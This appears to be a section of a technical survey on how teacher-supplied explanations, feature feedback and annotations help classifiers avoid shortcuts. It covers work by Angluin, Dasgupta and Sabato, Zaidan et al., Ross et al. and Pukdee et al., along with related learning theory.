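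Even knowing the correct family can help little. Suppose the teacher says that exactly one of the 2^d inputs belongs to class A. Angluin (1988) proved in *Queries and Concept Learning* that a student asking for labels may need 2^d − 1 questions to find that input. A student that always answers B would be right on every input except that one, but it would not be strongly robust.

Learning from labelled queries also requires a teacher who can answer them. Angluin pointed out that a system learning to read X-rays may have difficulty producing a simulated X-ray with exactly the features its query requires. As pictures, the queries in Theorem 3 would be entirely black except for at most one white pixel, and a radiologist would answer "uncertain" to all of them.

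### A comparison of two variables

Ma and Ying's demonstrations use students that are easier to picture. In one, each input has 100 variables between 0 and 1, and the teacher labels it −1 if x₁ > x₁₀₀ and +1 otherwise. The student fits a linear regression without a constant term to 1,000 examples of each class and answers with the sign of the result.

Without further information, the regression gives some weight to all 100 variables. An attacker can leave x₁ and x₁₀₀ alone and move each of the others by ε in whichever direction pushes the result towards the wrong sign. If α is the list of weights, the student's answer changes once

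$$\epsilon > \frac{|\alpha^{T} x|}{\sum_{i=2}^{99} |\alpha_i|}.$$

By a rough calculation, the 98 unwanted weights would average about 0.04 in size but add up to about 3.5. If x₁ and x₁₀₀ differ by 0.1, moving the other variables by about 0.06 would be enough.

When the teacher says that only x₁ and x₁₀₀ matter, the student fits

$$\hat{y} = -2.01\,x_1 + 1.98\,x_{100}.$$

Changes to the other variables no longer have an effect, but some errors remain. For x₁ = 0.90 and x₁₀₀ = 0.91, the teacher answers +1, while the student gets −1.8090 + 1.8018 = −0.0072 and answers −1. The student makes such errors on about 0.7% of the possible pairs. If the teacher adds that the coefficients are integers, the student can round its own to −2 and 2. Its answer is then the sign of 2(x₁₀₀ − x₁), which agrees with the teacher everywhere as long as a result of exactly 0 counts as +1.

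The hint about integers works partly by luck, because the size of the coefficients depends on the units. If the variables ran from 0 to 10, the coefficients would be about −0.2 and 0.2, and both would round to 0. A teacher who said "I compare these two" would be more helpful.

This task has no shortcut, because the other 98 variables are unrelated to the label and receive weight only by chance. Given enough data from the same source, ordinary regression would approach the robust rule, with weights of −2 and 2 on the two relevant variables and 0 on the rest. The teacher's information therefore reduces the amount of data needed, but the model could learn the same rule without it from more data.

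The student could also have found the two variables that matter with 100 feature queries, by asking for each variable how often it is above one half and the label is +1. The answer would be 0.375 for x₁₀₀, 0.125 for x₁ and 0.25 for every other variable.

### Discs, squares and texture

The other demonstration does contain a shortcut. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, has to tell discs from squares in greyscale pictures of 100 × 100 pixels. The shapes vary in size and position. In the 1,000 training images, every square has a fine checkerboard texture, with alternate pixels at half brightness, and every disc is plain white. Ma and Ying then test the network on new images of the same kind and on images where the discs have the texture and the squares do not.

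As training proceeds, accuracy on the ordinary test images rises to 100% and accuracy on the reversed ones falls to zero, because the network has learned to classify by texture. Ma and Ying next suppose that the teacher says to classify by shape, and they add a filtering step called max pooling before the network. It replaces each pixel with the brightest pixel in the 3 × 3 block around it. Inside a textured shape, every such block contains a white pixel, so the checkerboard disappears and the outline stays. Accuracy on the reversed images is then nearly as high as on the ordinary ones.

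This shows that removing a shortcut makes the network use the remaining feature. It does not show that a student can use the sentence "go by shape", because the experimenters identified the misleading feature themselves and chose a filter that erases it. That filter would not have helped if the squares had been grey all over, or if the texture had been made of broad stripes. The teacher's statement would still have been true, but someone would have had to design a different fix.

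Neither demonstration includes a student that asks questions. Both compare a student that has the teacher's information with one that has only the training data, so they show that the information is useful but not that a student needs an active teacher to get it. For the discs and squares, the labels of a few plain squares and textured discs might well have been enough.

### Answering each mistake with a feature

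Another line of work combines asking and telling. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, studied a teacher that volunteers a small piece of information whenever the student makes a mistake. Each round has up to three steps:

1. A new input arrives, for instance a seahorse.
2. The student predicts a label and names an earlier example that it considers similar: "mammal, like the horse".
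3. If the label is wrong, the teacher gives the right one and a feature that separates the two examples: "fish, because it lives in water".

The theory assumes that the inputs fall into m groups, such as land mammals and bony fish, and that all members of a group have the same label. The student is not given the groups. For any two groups with different labels, some feature must be true of every member of one and false of every member of the other. Living in water, for example, separates bony fish from land mammals. It does not have to separate all fish from all mammals, since whales live in water too.

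The student keeps a list of rules built from the teacher's features, plus a default answer for inputs that no rule covers. Dasgupta and colleagues tested the student on 101 animals with 21 yes-or-no features and seven classes, using a simulated teacher that picked a distinguishing feature at random. The first animal was a frog, so the default was "amphibian". The student then classified a worm as an amphibian and learned that it was "other" because it had no backbone. The student added a rule that animals with no backbone are "other". Later a termite matched the rule, and the teacher replied that it was an insect because it had six legs. The student narrowed the rule to animals without a backbone and without six legs. After 14 mistakes it classified every animal correctly.

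In general, the student makes at most m² mistakes. Each rule stands for a different group, so there are at most m rules. A rule gains a condition only when it wrongly matches a member of another group, and the new condition excludes that whole group, so no rule has more than m conditions. Every mistake adds one condition to a rule, so there are at most m × m mistakes. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, proved that no algorithm can do better than order m² in the worst case.

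The bound holds for any sequence of inputs, even one an adversary chooses, and does not depend on the number of features. It also applies to decision trees, with one group for each leaf. For parities, the bound still grows exponentially if the available features are single coordinates, because a parity of k coordinates then has 2^k groups and the bound becomes 4^k.

This student is also protected against some shortcuts, because it builds its rules only from features that the teacher has named. In the task with discs and squares, the teacher might respond to its first mistake with "this one has corners", and its rules would never use texture. The protocol would not protect an ordinary neural network in this way. Once the network had learned to classify by texture, it would make no more mistakes on the training images, so the teacher would have no reason to correct it.

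The theorems of Ma and Ying change both the student's knowledge and the type of question. An example in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) changes only the feedback. The inputs are infinite sequences of zeros and ones, and the label is the value at one position unknown to the student. If the teacher gives only labels, an adversary can choose inputs that force a mistake in every round. With feature feedback, the student makes at most one mistake. It answers 0 and names the sequence of all zeros as its similar example until it makes a mistake. The only feature the teacher can then give is the position that decides the label.

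The contrast is smaller when the number of positions is finite. A student that knows the label is the value at one of a million positions can answer by majority vote among the positions still possible, a strategy that Angluin also describes. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so labels alone lead to at most 19 mistakes, which is more than one but still manageable.

The protocol requires more work from the teacher than labelling does. In the published reviews of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018) from NIPS, a machine learning conference, one reviewer objected that the method seemed to shift the whole effort of building the model onto the user. After Dasgupta and colleagues replied, the reviewer still found the student too passive but agreed that the feedback was not much harder to give than labels. The student must also be able to check each feature on new inputs.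 This is easy with a table of animals, but with photographs someone has to supply a stripe detector before the student can use "it has stripes".

### When the teacher makes mistakes

The bound of m² assumes that the teacher makes no mistakes and that there are no odd cases such as the platypus. Dasgupta and Sabato allowed up to k exceptions, where the label or the feature does not fit the groups. They first showed why the student should not treat exceptions as part of the rule. Suppose there are d features, and every input belongs to class A except the one for which all d features are false. A single group would be enough without the exception, but including it in the rule requires d groups for class A, one for each feature that can separate an input from the exception, plus one group for the exception itself. The bound on mistakes then grows with the number of features, which may be infinite.

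Their algorithm tolerates exceptions by waiting for repeated evidence before it changes a rule and by deleting rules that go wrong too often. Sabato (2023), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found a simpler method with a better bound. A sound rule never needs more than m − 1 conditions, so a rule that reaches m must come from an exception, and the algorithm deletes it. The total number of mistakes is then at most

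$$m(m-1) + mk.$$

With 10 groups and 5 exceptions, this limit is 140 mistakes, compared with 915 for the 2020 algorithm if the exceptions may all involve the same feature. With no exceptions, the first limit falls to 90, so each error by the teacher can add up to 10 mistakes by the student.

Bar Oz and colleagues showed that errors by other kinds of teacher can cause more student mistakes. Let D be the most mistakes the best student can make with a perfect teacher. If the teacher errs up to k times, a student can always keep its mistakes to (k + 1)D + k by starting again whenever it has made more than D. For some teachers, no student can do much better. Bar Oz and colleagues constructed these teachers with secret sharing, a method from cryptography that splits a message into pieces so that D of them reveal it and D − 1 reveal nothing. A student that names a mislabelled example as its comparison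 can collect D useless pieces before it discovers the error.

When the teacher gives only labels, k wrong labels add about k mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly, of order √(kD). Explanations can therefore reduce a student's mistakes when the teacher is reliable, but make each of the teacher's errors cause more of them. How many more depends on the type of rule, and Bar Oz and colleagues leave open which properties of a rule determine the number.

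## How is information about features built into training?

The student in discriminative feature feedback builds its rules directly from the features its teacher names. A neural network has only numerical parameters, so whoever trains it has to turn "this word matters" or "ignore that corner" into extra training examples, an extra term in the loss or a change to the inputs. The same annotation on the same image can have quite different effects depending on the method.

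### Less confidence without the evidence

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, trained a model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. An annotator highlighted the phrases that justified each label, such as "the romance was enchanting". Zaidan and colleagues then deleted each phrase from its review to make a contrast example. The model should be less sure of the label without that part of the evidence.

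Their model was a support vector machine, which is a maximum-margin classifier like the one in Ma and Ying's example, but with some tolerance for errors. It multiplies a review's features x by weights w and answers with the sign of the result. With labels y of +1 or −1, ordinary training requires each review i to satisfy

$$w \cdot x_i\, y_i \geq 1 - \xi_i,$$

where the slack ξ_i ≥ 0 is the amount by which the review may miss the target. For the contrast example v_ij, which lacks phrase j, they added

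$$w \cdot (x_i - v_{ij})\, y_i \geq \mu\,(1 - \xi_{ij}).$$

Training then minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i + C_{\text{contrast}} \sum_{i,j} \xi_{ij}.$$

The margin μ sets how far the model's confidence must fall when the phrase is removed. C and C_contrast set the penalties for violating the ordinary constraint and the new one, respectively. Dividing the new constraint by μ gives it the same form as the ordinary one, so standard software can treat (x_i − v_ij)/μ as one more training example.

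The features recorded only whether each of 17,744 words and punctuation marks occurred in a review. The difference x_i − v_ij is therefore zero except for words that occur in the deleted phrase and nowhere else in the review. The constraint requires the combined weights of those words to favour the label. The annotator does not have to say which word in the phrase supports the label, or even know what the model's features are.

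One of the three researchers annotated 1,800 reviews, averaging 8.55 phrases per review. With 1,600 training reviews, the contrast examples raised accuracy on 200 held-out reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%, which cut errors by 32%. Annotating only half of the training reviews gave 91.7% accuracy.

The gain is smaller if we count annotation time. In timed trials, three of four annotators took roughly twice as long to label reviews and mark phrases as to label alone, and the fourth took more than four times as long. At twice the time per review, 800 reviews with marked phrases take about as long to annotate as 1,600 with labels alone. Training on the 800 gave 89.3% accuracy, and training on the 1,600 gave 88.5%.

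An ordinary support vector machine performed best when trained on the full reviews, worse when trained on the reviews with the highlighted phrases removed, and worst when trained on the phrases alone.

The constraint sets a minimum for the marked words but no maximum for the others, so a website name that happened to appear in every positive review could still get a large weight. The experiment shows that rationales help a model learn from limited data, but it does not test a shortcut shift, because the test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews.

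### A penalty for the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the opposite kind of mark, which shows the parts of an input that should not matter. Their loss is

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|^2.$$

Ross and colleagues call the three terms "right answers", "right reasons" and "regular". The first two are built from

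$$L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}, \qquad L_{\text{reasons}} = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial \log \hat{y}_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}\Big)^2.$$

Here x_nd is feature d of example n, and ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to class k for that example. The label y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The mask A_nd is 1 if the teacher has marked feature d as irrelevant for example n, and 0 otherwise. The model's parameters are θ.

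The "right answers" term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which falls as the model assigns higher probability to the correct labels. The "right reasons" term penalises the square of the input gradient wherever the mask is 1. The input gradient is a simple attribution that measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly. The "regular" term keeps the parameters small, which makes the model smoother.

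Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones. Even a relevant feature should often have a small gradient when an example is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be.

Speed was one reason for choosing gradients, because training requires an attribution for every marked example at every step. LIME, a common alternative, changes the input many times and fits a simple model to the results. On small images of handwritten digits, LIME took 1.54 seconds per explanation and the gradient took 0.000045 seconds. For 60,000 images, that is about 26 hours with LIME and 3 seconds with the gradient.

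A logistic model with two features shows what the penalty does. Let

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)}}$$

be the probability of class A, and suppose the teacher marks x₂ as irrelevant. The derivative of log p with respect to x₂ is (1 − p)w₂, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −pw₂. They add up to (1 − 2p)w₂, so each example contributes a penalty of

$$\lambda\,(1 - 2p)^2\, w_2^2.$$

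For w₂ = 2, this gives:

| Probability p | 1 − 2p | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 2.56λ |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.64λ |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty vanishes at the decision boundary, where a small change in x₂ can most easily change the answer. This does little harm in a logistic model, because w₂ is the same for every example and the penalty on confidently classified examples still pushes it towards zero. In a neural network, however, the gradient can differ from one input to the next.

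The model can also reduce the penalty without relying less on x₂. If its confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.7 while w₂ stays at 2, the penalty drops by three quarters.

A version of the penalty that used only the log probability of the predicted class would be 0.04λ at p = 0.9 and λ at p = 0.5, so it would nearly disappear for the confident predictions that training tends to produce. Ross and colleagues found this version comparable to the one that sums over classes, which was slightly more stable. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, describe GradMask, which penalises the gradient of the difference between the two classes' raw scores. In the logistic example, the size of that gradient stays at 2 as p approaches 0.5, so the penalty does not fade near the boundary.

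The strength λ₁ is hard to choose because researchers usually choose such settings by accuracy on held-out data. If those data contain the same shortcut, the model that scores best may be one that uses it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are about equal. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ₁ reduced the model to guessing.

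### The first experiments

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on small neural networks, using data with more than one workable rule. Their toy images had 5 × 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule was enough to label every image correctly, and without marks the network always learned to use the corners.

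When Ross and colleagues marked the corners as irrelevant, the network switched from using the corners to using the top row. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset, but only 50 if every training batch included marked images. Over a wide range of intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of both rules. Ross and colleagues judged the switch by where the largest gradients were, but the penalty also acts on gradients, so images on which the two rules disagreed would have been a stronger test.

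Marking everything except the corners as irrelevant also cut the number of images the network needed to reach 95% accuracy, from almost 10,000 without marks to fewer than 100. Marking only the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy when there were few images. The other rule, that three pixels all differ, may be harder to learn, since three pixels can all differ in 24 ways and four corners can match in only 4.

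Decoy MNIST is a harder test, made from a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues added a grey 4 × 4 square to a random corner of each image. In training, the square's brightness was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so the square was 180 for a 3 and 80 for a 7. In the test images, the brightness was random. Without the penalty, the network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. With the squares marked as irrelevant, its test accuracy matched the 96% that the same network reached on ordinary digits.

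The Iris-Cancer data combined four measurements of a flower with 30 measurements of a tumour, so that either set helped predict the label. The network averaged 92% accuracy on test data with all the measurements and 81% without the flower measurements. With the penalty on the flower measurements, accuracy was almost the same with or without them.

The researchers planted the shortcuts in Decoy MNIST and Iris-Cancer themselves, so they could mark every part of them correctly. The results are good evidence that the penalty can change which rule a network learns, but a radiologist would rarely be able to mark a shortcut so completely.

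### Searching for other rules without marks

Ross and colleagues also proposed a search for cases where nobody has marked anything. It starts by training an ordinary model, then marks the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant and trains a new model. Each further round adds to the marks:

$$A_0 = 0, \qquad \theta_i = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta, X, y, A_i), \qquad A_{i+1} = A_i \cup M_c[f_X \mid \theta_i].$$

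The function M_c marks every gradient component whose size is at least a fraction c of the largest. Ross and colleagues often used c = 0.67, which selected 2–5% of the components. The method produces a series of models that fit the labels for different reasons, and an expert can choose one by looking at their attributions. The expert then only has to recognise a good rule, which may be easier than describing one in advance.

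On the toy images, the second model used the top-row rule and the third did no better than guessing, as expected, since only two rules work. On Decoy MNIST, one extra round restored test accuracy to the level for ordinary digits, although some later models began to use the grey squares again. The Iris-Cancer search also produced models that did worse in training but better in testing. For the online posts about atheism and Christianity, the models relied on different words in each round, but their test accuracy was unstable. An expert would still have to choose between such models without seeing results from the changed test data.

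The 2017 paper said that the search had covered all the possible models once accuracy fell or the explanations stopped changing. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) says only that the search "may have" done so, because the marks can spread until they cover every feature.

Ross gives the example of two features that are both positive in one class and both negative in the other, much like Ma and Ying's two corners. If the first model weights both features equally, their gradients are the same size and M_c marks both. Every later model is then penalised on both features, so the search may never find the model that uses x₁ alone. Ross also explored training the models at the same time, which avoids some of these failures.

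### A gradient describes only one point

The penalty measures gradients only at the training examples. Suppose a shortcut x₂ is always 0 or 1 in training, and the model's score contains

$$s(x_2) = 3x_2^2 - 2x_2^3.$$

The slope of s is 6x₂(1 − x₂), which is zero at x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1. But s rises from 0 to 1 between those points, so the model can depend heavily on the shortcut without incurring a penalty.

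In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) showed that this can happen in practice. They trained a small network on two-dimensional data and penalised its gradient in the irrelevant direction. The decision boundary had the correct direction near each training point but curved in between, and it became straight only when they also applied strong smoothing through the "regular" term. They proved a related result for Gaussian process regression, which fits smooth functions to data. Even if the slope in the irrelevant direction is zero at every training point, changing the irrelevant feature still changes the output, and keeping that change small requires a very smooth function.

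Smoothing does not distinguish between relevant and irrelevant features, so it can also make the useful ones harder to learn. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, instead penalise the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each example:

$$\lambda \max_{\|\xi\| < \epsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|_2.$$

The mask m is 1 for irrelevant features, and ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element, so only the irrelevant part of the input changes. In the example with s(x₂), looking up to 0.1 away from x₂ = 0 would reveal a slope of 0.54, and looking 0.5 away would reveal the steepest slope, 1.5.

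Computing the exact maximum takes too much computation for large networks. Ghitu and colleagues therefore estimate it from random samples, search for it with the methods used in adversarial attacks, or calculate an upper bound. In their own runs on Decoy MNIST, accuracy was 63.9% without a penalty, 92.2% with the original penalty and 97.0% with the upper bound.

Heo and colleagues' solution does not need gradients as explanations. They change the irrelevant part of each input and train the model to give the right answer anyway:

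$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \delta \odot m), y\big).$$

This is adversarial training restricted to the features the teacher marked. With κ = 1, it could move x₂ from 0 to 1, which would reveal any reliance of the model on s(x₂).

Perturbing irrelevant features works less well when there are many of them, because the added noise largely cancels out across features. Heo and colleagues analysed a linear model with D irrelevant features, each equal to the number the model has to predict, and one relevant feature equal to that number plus noise with variance 1/K. If training adds independent random noise to the irrelevant features, the relevant one gets a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, this weight is 0.5 for 10 irrelevant features and 0.1 for 90. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining the perturbations with the gradient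 penalty.

### Matching activations and scrambling images

Viviano and colleagues tested two methods that leave attributions out of training altogether. In both, the teacher outlines the relevant region of an image x. The mask x_seg is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, and the scrambled image is

$$x_{\text{masked}} = x \cdot x_{\text{seg}} + \text{shuffle}(x) \cdot (1 - x_{\text{seg}}).$$

Shuffling puts the pixels outside the outline in a new random order each time the image appears in training. This destroys any shapes in the background without adding a constant pattern that the network could learn instead. It also keeps the overall distribution of brightness the same.

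Their own method, ActDiff (short for "activation difference"), passes both the full and the scrambled image through the network. It then compares the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes, at one layer l:

$$L = L_{\text{clf}} + \lambda_{\text{act}}\, \big\| o_l(x_{\text{masked}}) - o_l(x) \big\|_2.$$

L_clf is the ordinary classification loss, and o_l(x) is the list of activations for the image x. Viviano and colleagues compared activations near the end of an 18-layer network. If the lists for the real and scrambled backgrounds are identical, later layers have no information about which background the image had, so they cannot use its shapes. Another version trains a second network to distinguish the two lists and trains the main network to prevent this, but it was much harder to train.

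The simpler method is to train only on scrambled images and test on full ones. Viviano and colleagues included it as a control, called "Masked". The network cannot learn a shortcut from shapes that are missing from its training images, but it is also not trained to ignore a real background. A pattern detector learned inside the outline may respond to something similar outside it. ActDiff addresses this by also training the network on the full images.

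Shuffling the background pixels does not remove every clue to the label. In Decoy MNIST, it would scatter the 16 pixels of a grey square across the background, but their brightness would still identify the digit. Filling the background with a single colour would remove this clue.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* fills image backgrounds with the dataset's average background colour. Its "sufficiency" objective trains the network on these images alongside the originals. The shortcut still helps the network on the originals, so it could in principle learn to use the object when the background is blank and the shortcut whenever one is available. ActDiff discourages this by comparing activations.

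The paper's "uncertainty" objective covers the object instead and trains the network to give every class the same probability. This is a stricter version of Zaidan and colleagues' idea, which required only lower confidence. The cover is a circle because a shoe-shaped cover, for example, would reveal a shoe.

### Penalise or remove?

| Method | What the teacher marks | What training requires | What it assumes |
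|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast examples | Evidence for the label | Lower confidence without the evidence | The evidence can be deleted cleanly |
| Gradient penalty | Irrelevant features | Small gradients for those features | Small gradients at the training examples mean little reliance elsewhere |
| Perturbations | Irrelevant features | The right answer when those features change | The changes used in training are like those that matter later |
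| ActDiff | Relevant region | Similar activations with a real and a scrambled background | Scrambling destroys the shortcut and leaves the evidence |
| Scrambled images only | Relevant region | The right answer from scrambled images | The same, and the network can cope with real backgrounds it has never seen |

Ross and colleagues preferred a soft penalty to removal because people's marks can be wrong. If a radiologist's outline misses part of a cloudy patch, scrambling the rest of the image destroys that evidence. With a penalty, the network can still use the part outside the outline if it improves the predictions enough, but it may keep using a very predictive shortcut for the same reason. Removal makes more sense when the marks are certain and cover the whole shortcut. In the Iris-Cancer data, for example, deleting the four flower columns would have been simpler than penalising them.

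Unmarked features may still be relevant. Zaidan and colleagues told annotators that they need not mark everything. One student annotator marked about 5 phrases per review and another about 10. The second marked at least part of 70% of the first one's phrases, while the first marked at least part of only 42% of the second's. Contrast examples can still work despite such gaps because they place no restriction on unmarked words. A method that treats everything unmarked as irrelevant would penalize the model for using good evidence that the annotator skipped.

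All of these methods work best when the shortcut occupies different pixels or words from the evidence, such as a coloured patch in the corner of an image, away from the object. A colour cast over the whole image is harder to separate from the object, and *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* found that training on the object alone helped less in that case. An outline around the lungs would also fail to exclude clues to the hospital that lie inside it, and Viviano and colleagues warn that their methods do not guarantee protection against shortcuts within the marked region.

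Sometimes the evidence cannot be removed. Zaidan and colleagues give the example of an annotator who marks the place where the lines of an "8" cross, to show why it is not a "0". Painting those pixels black or white would create new shapes that the model might respond to. Ignoring every feature that depends on those pixels would discard too much, including features that describe the whole digit.

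## What does theory say the information is worth?

Zaidan and colleagues had to run an experiment to find out how much their marked phrases helped. A theory would predict, before anyone collects an explanation, how many labels it can replace. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) derived such predictions in *Learning with Explanation Constraints* by treating an explanation as a restriction on which models the student may choose.

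### A smaller set of candidate models

In their framework, an explanation is a function g(h, x) that takes a model h and an input x and returns one or more numbers, such as the gradient of the model's output at x. The teacher supplies a set C(x) of acceptable values. To exclude a feature x₂, for example, the teacher would require the derivative of the output with respect to x₂ to be 0. A loss φ(h, x) is zero when g(h, x) lies in C(x) and otherwise measures the violation. The student may use any model whose average violation over the training distribution D is at most τ:

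$$\mathcal{H}_{\phi,\tau} = \{\,h \in \mathcal{H} : \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\phi(h,x)] \leq \tau\,\}.$$

This class is smaller than the full class 𝓗, so fewer of its models can fit the training labels by luck. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with Rademacher complexity. Give each of n inputs a random sign σ_i, +1 or −1, and find the model whose outputs match the signs best:

$$R_n(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, h(x_i)\Big].$$

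A class with high complexity can fit pure noise, so a good fit to real labels is weak evidence that the model is right.

Their Theorem 3.2 concerns a student with n labelled inputs and k inputs with explanations, all drawn from D. Among the models whose average violation on the k inputs is at most τ, the student picks the one with the fewest errors on the labelled inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new inputs from D satisfies

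$$\text{err}_D(h) \leq \text{err}_D\big(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon_k}\big) + 2R_n\big(\mathcal{H}_{\phi,\tau+\varepsilon_k}\big) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The first term is the error of the best model that satisfies a slightly stricter constraint. The second is the complexity of the restricted class, and it is the term that explanations reduce. The third allows for an unlucky sample of labels. The margin ε_k is there because the student checks the constraint on only k inputs:

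$$\varepsilon_k = \sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/(2k)} + 2R_k(\mathcal{G}).$$

It shrinks as k grows. It also depends on 𝓖, the set of functions φ(h, ·) for all the models h, so a complicated constraint needs more explained inputs than a simple one.

If the best model overall violates the constraint, a small τ excludes it and raises the first term, while a large τ keeps it but reduces the complexity less. With unlimited labels, the complexity term vanishes with or without explanations, so the constraint no longer helps but can still exclude good models.

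In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, the hospital was a shortcut that predicted pneumonia well on new images from the same sources. A constraint against using it could exclude the most accurate model for D, so the constraint would be harmful by the theorem's measure, even though it might help at another hospital.

### How many labels does a hint replace?

Theorem 4.1 puts a number on the saving in a simple case. The inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the models are linear, with weight vectors no longer than B. The teacher supplies a reference direction, and the student's weights must lie within an angle τ of it. The complexity is then at most

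$$\frac{B}{\sqrt{n}}\Big(p\,\sin\tau + \frac{1-p}{2}\Big), \qquad p = \text{erf}\Big(\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\sin\tau}{\sqrt{2}}\Big).$$

The error function erf gives p, the approximate probability that a random direction is within τ of being perpendicular to the reference. Without the hint, the standard bound is B/√n, so the bracket is the factor by which the hint reduces it.

For d = 100 and τ = 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees), sin τ is 0.0998 and p is about 0.682. The factor is

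$$0.682 \times 0.0998 + \frac{1 - 0.682}{2} \approx 0.068 + 0.159 = 0.227.$$

The complexity bound falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a student with the hint reaches the same bound with about one nineteenth as many labels (0.227² ≈ 0.052).

This compares two upper bounds, not actual error rates. The formula is also loose. At τ = 0, where the teacher gives the exact direction, it returns a factor of 0.5, which is worse than the factor at τ = 0.1 radian. A rough calculation from the more precise expression in the paper's appendix gives about 0.04 at τ = 0 and 0.11 at τ = 0.1. The hint therefore reduces complexity by more than the theorem guarantees.

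However, the saving applies only to the complexity term. The third term of Theorem 3.2, which the hint does not reduce, is 0.09 with 1,000 labels at 95% confidence and rises to 0.41 with a nineteenth as many labels.

The hint is also very informative. Two linear classifiers whose weight vectors are 0.1 radian apart disagree on 0.1/π, or 3.2%, of the inputs on this sphere. If the correct weights are within the permitted angle of the reference direction, a student could copy that direction without using any labels and be wrong at most 3.2% of the time.

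A more common hint names the relevant features. On the same sphere, a student restricted to s of the d features has a complexity of at most B√(s/d)/√n, so it needs s/d times as many labels for the same bound. Telling the student which 3 of 100 features matter would cut the labels needed to 3% of the original number, and telling it to ignore half of the features would cut them by half.

The hint's value also depends on how the inputs are distributed. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the inputs lie mostly along the reference direction, the hint only halves the complexity, because the inputs already indicate much of what the teacher would say. The hint helps most when the inputs are nearly perpendicular to that direction and many different linear models remain plausible.

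### Training with constraints

The obvious way to use a constraint is to add φ to the training loss, as the gradient penalty does. In Pukdee and colleagues' experiments, computing the updates for such a term took 2.5 times as long as for the ordinary loss. They propose an alternative that uses unlabelled inputs and alternates between two steps:

1. Find a model that satisfies the constraint and agrees as closely as possible with the current student on the unlabelled inputs.
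2. Train the student on the real labels and on that model's answers to the unlabelled inputs.

They tested this on classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The explanations came from a simple rule written by a person, such as checking whether a review contains the word "delicious". An approximate gradient of the rule indicated which features should matter, so nobody had to mark individual reviews. The experiment used 500 unlabelled reviews, 150 explained ones and two rounds of the procedure. Averaged over 40 runs, the method was more accurate for most numbers of labelled reviews than ordinary training, a direct penalty, and self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers to unlabelled inputs.

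The theory predicts that such gains shrink as labels accumulate. In a test on artificial data with a small neural network and 20 explained inputs, self-training without explanations caught up once there were enough labels. With the direct penalty, the network's gradients matched the target less well on new inputs than on the training data, even though both came from the same distribution.

### Privileged information

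An older theory makes a larger claim. *A New Learning Paradigm* (Vapnik and Vashist, 2009) proposed giving a model "privileged information", which is available during training but not afterwards. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of a model that classifies biopsy images. During training the model also has the pathologist's written report on each image, but when it is used during surgery it has only the image.

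The argument starts from two rates of learning. If some model in the class fits the training data without errors, the bound on its error falls in proportion to 1/n. If none does, the excess error falls in proportion to 1/√n. Reaching the same bound takes about 320 examples in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

They suspected that the slower rate comes from having too much to estimate. A support vector machine has to find its weights and also the slack, or permitted miss, for each example. If an all-knowing teacher supplied the slacks of the best possible rule, the student would learn at the faster rate. Real teachers do not know these numbers, but their comments may show which examples are hard, and the student can estimate the slacks from the comments. With probability 1 − δ, the student's error is then at most

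$$P\big(f^*(x^*) \geq 0\big) + O^*\Big(\frac{V + V^* - \ln\delta}{n}\Big).$$

Here x* is the privileged information and f* is the function that estimates slack from it. V measures the flexibility of the student's models, and V* measures the flexibility of the slack functions. O* omits logarithmic factors.

The second term falls at the fast rate, but this advantage is lost unless the first term also approaches its best value quickly. Vapnik and Izmailov acknowledge that the first term normally approaches that value at the slow rate, √(V*/n). The faster overall rate therefore requires privileged information from which the student can learn unusually quickly which examples are hard. They describe choosing such information as the skill of a good teacher, so the theorem largely assumes that the information is useful, which is what we want to find out.

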